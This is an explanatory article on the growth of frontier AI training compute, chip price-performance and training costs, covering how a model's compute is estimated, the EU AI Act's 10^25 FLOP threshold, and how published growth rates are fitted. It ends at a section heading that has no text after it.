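# Trends in frontier AI training compute, chip prices and the cost of training large models

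## What training compute is and how its growth is expressed

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model does its task well. Each round of adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. The total for the largest models has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Computing has become cheaper much more slowly, so developers have had to spend more and more to sustain that growth.

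Researchers track compute largely because they can count it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress, and described compute as "unusually quantifiable" compared with the other two. More compute has also tended to produce better models, regularly enough for researchers to formulate "scaling laws", equations that relate a model's performance to its inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites these laws in explaining why developers buy so much compute.

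### Operations, chips and clusters

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The research institute Epoch AI maintains the largest public databases on training compute. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the number of FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes earlier experiments and abandoned runs, which can add up to a lot of computing.

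Chips often multiply two numbers and add the product to a third in a single step. Some authors count that step as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two because chip makers do so when they advertise speeds. Comparing figures that use different conventions can therefore introduce an error of a factor of two. The Epoch AI figures behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also give every operation the same weight, whatever its precision, even though a chip can do arithmetic on less precise 8-bit numbers roughly twice as fast as on 16-bit ones.

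FLOP/s measures how many operations a machine performs per second, while FLOP counts the total. Older sources use "FLOPS" for both, and some use the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in one day, or a little under 10^20 FLOP.

The arithmetic is done by AI chips, which are processors specialised for carrying out huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's GPUs (descendants of its graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series as the leading examples. Nvidia's current B300 chip has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Training runs fall well short of such peaks because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that one pretraining run on B300s had a utilisation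 (the share of peak speed achieved) of 21% in steady running, or 18% including the slow stretches after restarts.

Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, one of the largest publicly estimated totals. A single B300 at 21% utilisation would need more than 33,000 years to do this, while 100,000 of them at the same utilisation would need about four months. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster and split the work among them. Since clusters contain chips of different makes and ages, analysts often convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of growth rates and other key figures.

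### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Software splits a very large body of text into short pieces called tokens, about four for every three English words. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

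Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Epoch AI aims to include both stages in its figures for a model's training compute.

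Inference means running a model to get answers from it. Training compute excludes the inference a finished model does for its users, though this may well run on the same chips. But part of post-training is also inference, because a model in reinforcement learning has to produce attempts before they can be rewarded.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes earlier progress largely to bigger models, more data and more computing in initial training, but finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used. Pretraining has also continued to improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, has fallen about seven times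 faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Training compute is only one input to a model's capabilities, so two models with the same total can differ considerably in what they can do, depending on the methods used to build them and how much computing they get when they answer.

### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

On 5 November 2026 Epoch AI updated its dashboard, which gives the three rates that matter most here:

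- The training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. "Frontier" in this series means the top five models by training compute.
- The performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown 1.49x a year since 2023.
- The cost of training has grown 3.5x a year.

Each of these is a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A quantity growing at 5x a year is five times as large after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three. A growth factor of 1.49 is the same as growth of 49%, and a growth factor of 5 is the same as growth of 400%, so it helps to check which convention an author is using.

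Growth of this kind is hard to show on an ordinary chart, because a scale that fits the latest value flattens everything more than two or three years old along the bottom. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity with a constant growth factor appears as a straight line, which is steeper when growth is faster and bends when the growth rate changes. OpenAI found such a bend at 2012 when it extended its data back to 1959. Until then, the compute of notable AI systems doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles in about that time. From 2012 the doubling time was 3.4 months. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), using Epoch AI's data, puts the bend at 2010 and the doubling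 time after it at about six months. Each growth rate is the slope of a line fitted to scattered estimates, so it depends on which models and years are included.

Because sources switch between growth factors and doubling times, a reader needs to convert. After *m* months, a quantity with growth factor *g* has multiplied by *g*^(*m*/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *m* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

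where ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is always 8.32. For 5x a year, ln 5 is 1.609 and the doubling time comes to 5.2 months. For 1.49x a year, ln 1.49 is 0.399 and the answer is about 21 months. In the other direction, the growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time, so OpenAI's 3.4 months correspond to 2^3.53, or about 11.5x a year.

The third common way to express growth is in orders of magnitude (often written OOM) per year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the number per year is the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor.

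| Trend | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of large AI systems from 2012, as measured in 2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 months | 1.06 | about 205,000x |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 3,100x |
| Cost of training | 3.5x | 6.6 months | 0.54 | about 525x |
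| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49x | 21 months | 0.17 | about 7x |
| A two-year doubling, for comparison | 1.41x | 24 months | 0.15 | about 6x |

Orders of magnitude are convenient because they can be added, while growth factors have to be multiplied. Epoch AI describes the rise in training compute among the top five language models since 2020 as roughly 10,000-fold. That is four orders of magnitude, which would take a little under six years at a rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

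Published conversions do not always match the formula exactly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that cost had grown more slowly, by 2.4x a year since 2016, which it also gives as 0.38 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 9 months. The formula gives 9.5 months, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. Rounding matters more over longer periods. OpenAI's post describes its trend as roughly a factor of 10 each year, which compounds to 100,000 over five years, about half of what a 3.4-month doubling time gives.

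### Compute against the price of compute

The gap between growth of 5x and 1.49x per year widens quickly as the rates compound. If both held for five years, the compute in a frontier training run would grow by a factor of about 3,100 and the performance a dollar buys by a factor of about 7, so compute would outgrow performance per dollar by a factor of roughly 425.

The uncertainty in the rates does not make this gap go away. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year for training compute, which over five years means anything from about 1,000-fold to about 7,800-fold. For chips, whose price-performance Epoch AI averages over everything sold in a quarter and adjusts for inflation, the interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, or from about 5-fold to 13-fold over five years. Pair the slowest plausible growth in compute with the fastest plausible growth in chips and a factor of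 about 80 remains. It would take an error well outside both intervals to close it. (The two series do cover different years, 2020 onward for compute and 2023 to 2025 for chips, so five years of both together is an extrapolation and no record of any actual five years.)

Price-performance measures speed per dollar, while training compute is a total. A developer can raise the total without buying more chips by running them for longer or by increasing utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the run achieves. But a four-month run can be extended to eight months, not realistically to 400, and utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so most of a 425-fold gap has to be closed by spending more. With the same run length and utilisation, a developer who used $1 million worth of chips at the start would need about $425 million worth five years later to stay on trend.

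*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) did the same calculation with older figures, in which compute doubled every six months and chip efficiency doubled every two years. Compute then rises 16-fold in two years. Better chips account for a factor of two, so spending has to grow eightfold, or almost triple every year. The dashboard's rates imply slightly faster spending growth of about 3.4x a year (5 divided by 1.49), close to the 3.5x that Epoch AI reports for the cost of training. This match shouldn't be given much weight, because the rates are based on data from different years and "cost" can mean either the full price of the hardware or only the share of its value that a run uses up.

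The reliability of the growth rates depends first on the estimates for individual models. Many developers do not disclose how much compute a model took, so outsiders have to estimate it from public information about the model, the chips or the length of the training run. Continued growth also depends on who pays for it and how long they can do so. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, so the total cannot by itself be used to work out what any one model cost to train.

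## How the training compute of a single model is estimated

Outsiders can estimate the number of operations used to train a model from its size and the amount of text it learned from, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. Without either kind of information, they have to infer the number from the model's test scores or from remarks about its cost, which gives a larger error.

### Counting the operations

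A language model is "dense" if it uses all its parameters on every token. In training, each token first goes through a forward pass, in which the model calculates a prediction. Each parameter multiplies one number and the chip adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Then comes a backward pass, in which the software works out how to change the parameters to make the error smaller. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the software makes two calculations at each layer: one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass the error back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6:

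training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives this formula for language models. If a developer trains a model on the same text several times, the tokens count each time.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

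Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters, so a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and another with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

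The formula is an approximation because it leaves out the arithmetic language models do to compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. The Commission therefore recommends the formula only for models large enough to make that part negligible. For other designs, researchers add up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI did this for the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models now follow, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI had estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days for the same model, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about 10% more.

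For a sparse model, the formula should include only the parameters that are active for each token. The most common kind of sparse model, called a mixture of experts, contains many blocks of parameters ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. For example, if a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the correct count is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high. If a developer publishes only the total number of parameters, an outsider has to guess how many are active to use the formula.

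### Working from the chips

The other direct method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

OpenAI worked through both methods in the appendix to its 2018 analysis, using AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI took the midpoint of 5.5 days and assumed 33% utilisation, which gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

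To count the operations, OpenAI started from 1.2 million images, each of which the network saw 90 times. A forward pass took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Multiplying these figures together, then by 2 (for the two operations in each step) and by 3 (for the forward and backward passes), gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, or about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Repeating both calculations with OpenAI's published, rounded inputs gives 0.0057 and 0.0056, so the true gap between them may be even smaller.

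OpenAI did the same check on other systems of the period. All figures are in petaflop/s-days.

| System | Counting operations | Chips and time | Chip estimate as a multiple of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

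The agreement is good, but it depends on the assumed utilisation. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI used 50% instead of its usual 33%. With 33%, the chip estimate would have been about 0.16, roughly half the count. OpenAI warned that the chip method can easily be off by a factor of 2, and occasionally by more. It aimed to get its estimates as a whole within a factor of 2 to 3.

Utilisation is usually the hardest input for an outsider to know. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs, and estimates made at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 1.7. Some runs fall outside the range. An outsider who assumed 40% for the Beam pretraining run described earlier would have estimated about double its actual compute.

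A chip's peak speed can also be uncertain, because it differs by number format. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, but did not give the format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 4 because the format and the chip circuits used are unknown. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information for both methods.

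The chip method works better for developers, who can measure their own utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses this method to estimate the compute for each stage of training. For the largest model, the report bases its estimates partly on utilisation measured while training a smaller one.

Epoch AI grades its database entries by how uncertain they are. A "Confident" entry should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. Estimates made by counting operations from published details are "Confident", as are chip-based estimates in which utilisation is the only unknown.

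### When the developer discloses almost nothing

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, so a model's scores are weak evidence of its training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. To estimate the compute of a model for which it is undisclosed, Epoch AI finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates.

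To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with a true value of 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was less accurate, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP compared with a true value of 1.0 × 10^24.

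These tests were on models similar to those used to fit the curves, and the method has known problems with others. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so curves fitted to older models overstate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI declined to use the curves for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend heavily on how much compute that work uses. Nobody can use these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because Epoch AI assumed such a relationship to make them.

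Anthropic does not publish training compute, and Epoch AI has had to estimate its models in several ways:

- For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet it used benchmark scores, which gave 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it used comments from Anthropic that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This gave a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, and the database entry is 3.4 × 10^25.
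- For Claude Opus 4 it reasoned from the likely compute of earlier Claude models and of competitors' models. It arrived at a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and recorded 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative.

A version of the chip method starts from the cost of the run. Dividing that cost by the hourly price of one chip gives the number of chip-hours, which goes into the formula with a peak speed and a utilisation. Epoch AI used a cloud provider's rental prices to estimate the training compute of Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, in this way. Epoch's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

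An error of a factor of 2 or 3 matters little on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, as long as the errors don't all go the same way. It matters much more when a model is close to a legal limit. If the estimate for Claude 3 Opus were too high by the method's average error, the true figure would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's legal limit rather than above it.

### What belongs in the total

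That limit is 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than this is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk from highly capable models that could affect society as a whole. Its provider, usually the developer, must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and cyberattack. Which compute is counted therefore affects a company's legal duties. The European Commission says in its guidelines that providers should in general count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%.

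The Commission's guidelines, like Epoch AI's figures, exclude experiments. They leave out compute used for research that improved a model only through what people learned from it, including failed attempts to generate useful training data. They also leave out safety tests and other evaluations that don't make the model more capable.

Reinforcement learning counts toward training compute, but the formula of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token doesn't fit it well. When a model writes an attempt at a task, it makes only forward passes, which take about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Learning from that attempt takes roughly another 6. Attempts that the developer discards still use the first 2 but never appear among the training tokens. A second model may also grade the attempts. The Commission exempts the compute used to train this grader, but running it during training uses additional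 compute. The *Thomson* developers included that compute, counting 32 Nvidia B200 chips used only to score answers throughout each reinforcement learning stage.

An outsider who knows only the size of a model and of its pretraining dataset will miss the compute used outside pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, so the omission used to be small. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and on training data written by other models, and regulatory frameworks often leave out the compute used for these.

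**Training data written by a model** can take more compute to generate than to train on. A model with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third as much. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer of the smaller model must count both, unless the text is publicly available. If the larger model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

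When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total. A distilled model can therefore stay under 10^25 FLOP even though much of its ability comes from a model far above that threshold. The exemption avoids counting the same operations dozens of times when one large model is used to train dozens of small ones, but it weakens the link between a model's official total and what the model can do.

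**Fine-tuning** means further training of an existing model, often by a different company. Epoch AI includes the original pretraining in the total and records the fine-tuning separately. The Commission also counts the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer builds on. But a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than many large models took to train in full. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels for now.

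**Numerical precision** does not affect the count, because the Commission and Epoch AI both give all operations the same weight. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can record up to twice the compute with the same chips in the same time. This makes the total a less exact guide to what a run cost and how much useful work it did. But weighting operations by precision would mean deciding how much an 8-bit operation is worth, which may well vary from one model to another.

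The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an association of leading AI developers, treats compute as a stand-in for capabilities until better measures are ready. It argues that regulators who rely on compute need clear standards for how developers measure and report it.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Providers must estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they got it. If it doesn't, they should keep track of their compute in case later training takes the model over the threshold. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but pointing to safety measures is not enough. The Commission has been able to enforce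 these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

There is no public register of how many models this affects. Epoch AI searched leading developers' releases, benchmark rankings and popular downloads, and found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. The list stops around mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. It does not yet include Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 50 times the threshold.

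Epoch AI's list also doesn't show which models fall under the Act. Epoch AI counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, and includes models whether or not their developers offer them in the EU. For several entries, including OpenAI's video generator Sora, it had no numerical estimate. It inferred that Sora was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP because people preferred its videos to those of a Meta model trained with slightly less than that, and because OpenAI had more computing power available.

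*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Kumar and Manning projected the total computing available for AI, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The count was about 30 in April 2025, and their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They regard the median as closer to a lower bound because their data cover only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited.

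Kumar and Manning expected 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with an interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also projects the number above this threshold, but starts from the growth of the largest training run. Its median projection is about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. At a constant growth rate between those dates, the count would be about 120 at the start of 2029, well above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. The 2030 projection depends heavily on investment, with 61 models if spending on the largest clusters levels off and 528 if it booms.

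A fixed threshold covers more models every year because ordinary models eventually use as much compute as the largest ones once did. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They expected this to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The drawback is that a model could stop being covered because someone else trained a larger one, even though its capabilities had not changed.

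The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one by April. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

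## Which models count as the frontier and how a growth rate is fitted

To calculate a growth rate for training compute, researchers must choose which models to include, which years to cover and what shape of curve to fit to the estimates. Published rates for the largest models range from less than 1.5x to more than 11x a year, and much of that spread comes from these choices.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

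For their 2018 OpenAI analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez selected systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues count 15 of these systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). The series begins with AlexNet in September 2012, and its largest member is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. These two systems alone give a little over 18 doublings in about 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, which is close to the published doubling time of 3.4 months.

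OpenAI's appendix also lists important results from the same years that used little compute. The original transformer, published in June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero, used only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet. A line drawn from AlexNet to the transformer would have a doubling time of 14 months. OpenAI had good reason to leave such results out of the trend, because it wanted to know about the most powerful systems, but this means the 3.4-month doubling time doesn't describe AI research as a whole.

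In 2019 OpenAI published an addendum covering older systems, starting with the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. These gave the slower, two-year doubling time before 2012. Many of the older papers omit details of the computers involved, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Because the period is so long, an error of a factor of ten at one end would only change a two-year doubling time to about 1.8 or 2.3 years. The "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed, are barely visible in the data. OpenAI thought the compute available to researchers and their willingness to spend on larger experiments probably explained the overall pattern, but did not draw a strong conclusion.

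### Fitting a straight line

Most published rates come from a log-linear fit. The researcher takes the logarithm of each model's training compute, plots it against the publication date and finds the straight line

log₁₀(compute) = *a* + *b* × time in years

that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points as small as possible. The slope *b* is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so a slope of 0.7 means about 5x a year.

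The formula for the slope shows which models influence it most. If *y* is the logarithm of compute, *t* the date, and a bar marks an average,

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

Each model's compute affects the slope of the fitted line in proportion to how far the model's date is from the average date. An unusually large model makes the line steeper if it comes near the end of the period, makes it flatter if it comes near the beginning, and hardly changes the slope if it comes in the middle. AlphaGo Zero steepened the trend in OpenAI's series because it came at the end, but it flattens the trend in a series that runs from 2016 to 2022 because it comes early.

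The intervals around these rates usually come from the bootstrap. From a dataset of 100 models, for example, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models appear two or three times and others not at all. It fits a line to this new dataset and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes is the 90% interval. In every round, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

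A bootstrap interval shows how much the growth rate depends on which models ended up in the sample. It doesn't include the effect of defining the sample differently or of errors that change over time. If estimates for recent models from secretive developers were mostly too low, for example, every resampled dataset would have the same bias and the interval would still look narrow.

### Three eras and two kinds of model

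In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled around the time OpenAI published its trend. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months implied more than 500 times as much. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's finding as a doubling time of over two years.

They tried to explain both results with a larger dataset of 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable in some way, for instance through more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or deployment in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onward had had little time to collect citations, so the researchers used their own judgment for those. They dropped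 a few systems with extremely low compute for their time, then fitted three trends:

| Trend | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months | 1.5x |
| Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months | 4.3x |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months | 2.3x |

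The large-scale trend starts with the first version of AlphaGo, about two orders of magnitude above the regular one. To separate the two groups, Sevilla and colleagues used a Z-score, which measures how far a model's compute lies above the average for models published around the same time:

*Z* = (log compute − average log compute) / standard deviation of log compute

A model with a Z-score of at least 0.76 counted as large-scale. This threshold has no theoretical basis. The researchers picked out the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a threshold that gave the same selection. The choice of threshold has little effect on the estimated growth rate. In a check on models from 2016 to 2022, lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 increased the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and lengthened their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

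Sevilla and colleagues fitted their own data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to December 2017. The 31 models had a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Twice as many models gave nearly the same answer, so OpenAI's small sample was not the main problem. Either a single trend slowed down after 2017, or the new large-scale models appeared near the end of the period and raised the end of OpenAI's line. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the two-trend explanation because it fitted the later models better and because companies had begun to spend far more on a few flagship projects. However, they were "not confident" in the distinction.

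In their tables, the fitted growth rate also depends on the choice of period. For all models together, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months from then until February 2022. Over the whole period it doubled every 5.7 months, which is slower than in either part, because the two shorter trend lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, pulled up by the AlphaGo systems, and the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19, a 20-fold drop that the rates for the two parts don't include.

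### The running top ten

In 2024 Epoch AI published an update by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the earlier study. They replaced the Z-score with a simpler definition, under which a frontier model is one of the ten largest by training compute when it comes out. Adding minor models to the database doesn't affect this top-ten list, but it can change which models count as large under the Z-score, because a model's Z-score depends on all the models published around the same time.

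With the same data, the old definition would have given growth of 3.7x a year for the largest models between 2010 and May 2024, and the new one gives 5.3x. The length of the list matters much less. Epoch AI tried every length from the top five to the top 20 and got rates between 5.15x and 5.44x.

The study's main results are below. Most of the intervals are 90%, but Epoch AI labels a few as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

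| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Running top ten | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Running top ten, after a break in the trend | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Top ten language models, after a break | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
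| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

The notable models vary widely in training compute. Epoch AI's current table for this series includes GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Swift, a robotics system from the same year, at 5.3 × 10^16. GPT-4 used about 400 million times as much. Because compute varies so much, publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in its logarithm. The trend for notable models describes well-known AI work in general, while the top ten shows how much compute the largest developers used.

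Epoch AI has also changed its criteria for notable models. The 2024 study required more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use. *Inclusion*, in Epoch AI's database documentation, raises the citation requirement to 5,000 and adds models with a high training cost, such as more than $1 million in 2023 dollars. Few early models cost that much, so the cost criterion mainly adds recent, large models, which would tend to steepen the trend. The current series has 428 models. Its headline growth rate is 4.4x a year, but the results table on the same page gives 4.7x, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Both rates are higher than the 2024 study's 4.1x. New models, revised estimates and the changed criteria could all have contributed to the increase.

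Language models as a group grew much faster, at 9.5x a year, because they started far behind. In 2017 the largest systems played games, recognised images or translated text, and most language models were small experiments. Developers scaled them up until they were among the largest models of any kind, around the time of GPT-3 in mid-2020. After that the largest language models could only grow as fast as the frontier, and their rate fell to about 5x a year. The 9.5x figure combines a few years of catching up with a few years of ordinary growth, so projecting it forward would assume that the catching up continues.

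Growth rates fitted to a single company's models are less precise because each company has released only a few large models. Fitting only OpenAI's five main GPT models gives a rate of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4x to almost 63x. Epoch AI considered this estimate too noisy to use and preferred the wider set of OpenAI models. All the companies' intervals include 5x, but this is only weak agreement because one of them runs from 2.5x to 10.2x.

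### Whether the line bends in 2018

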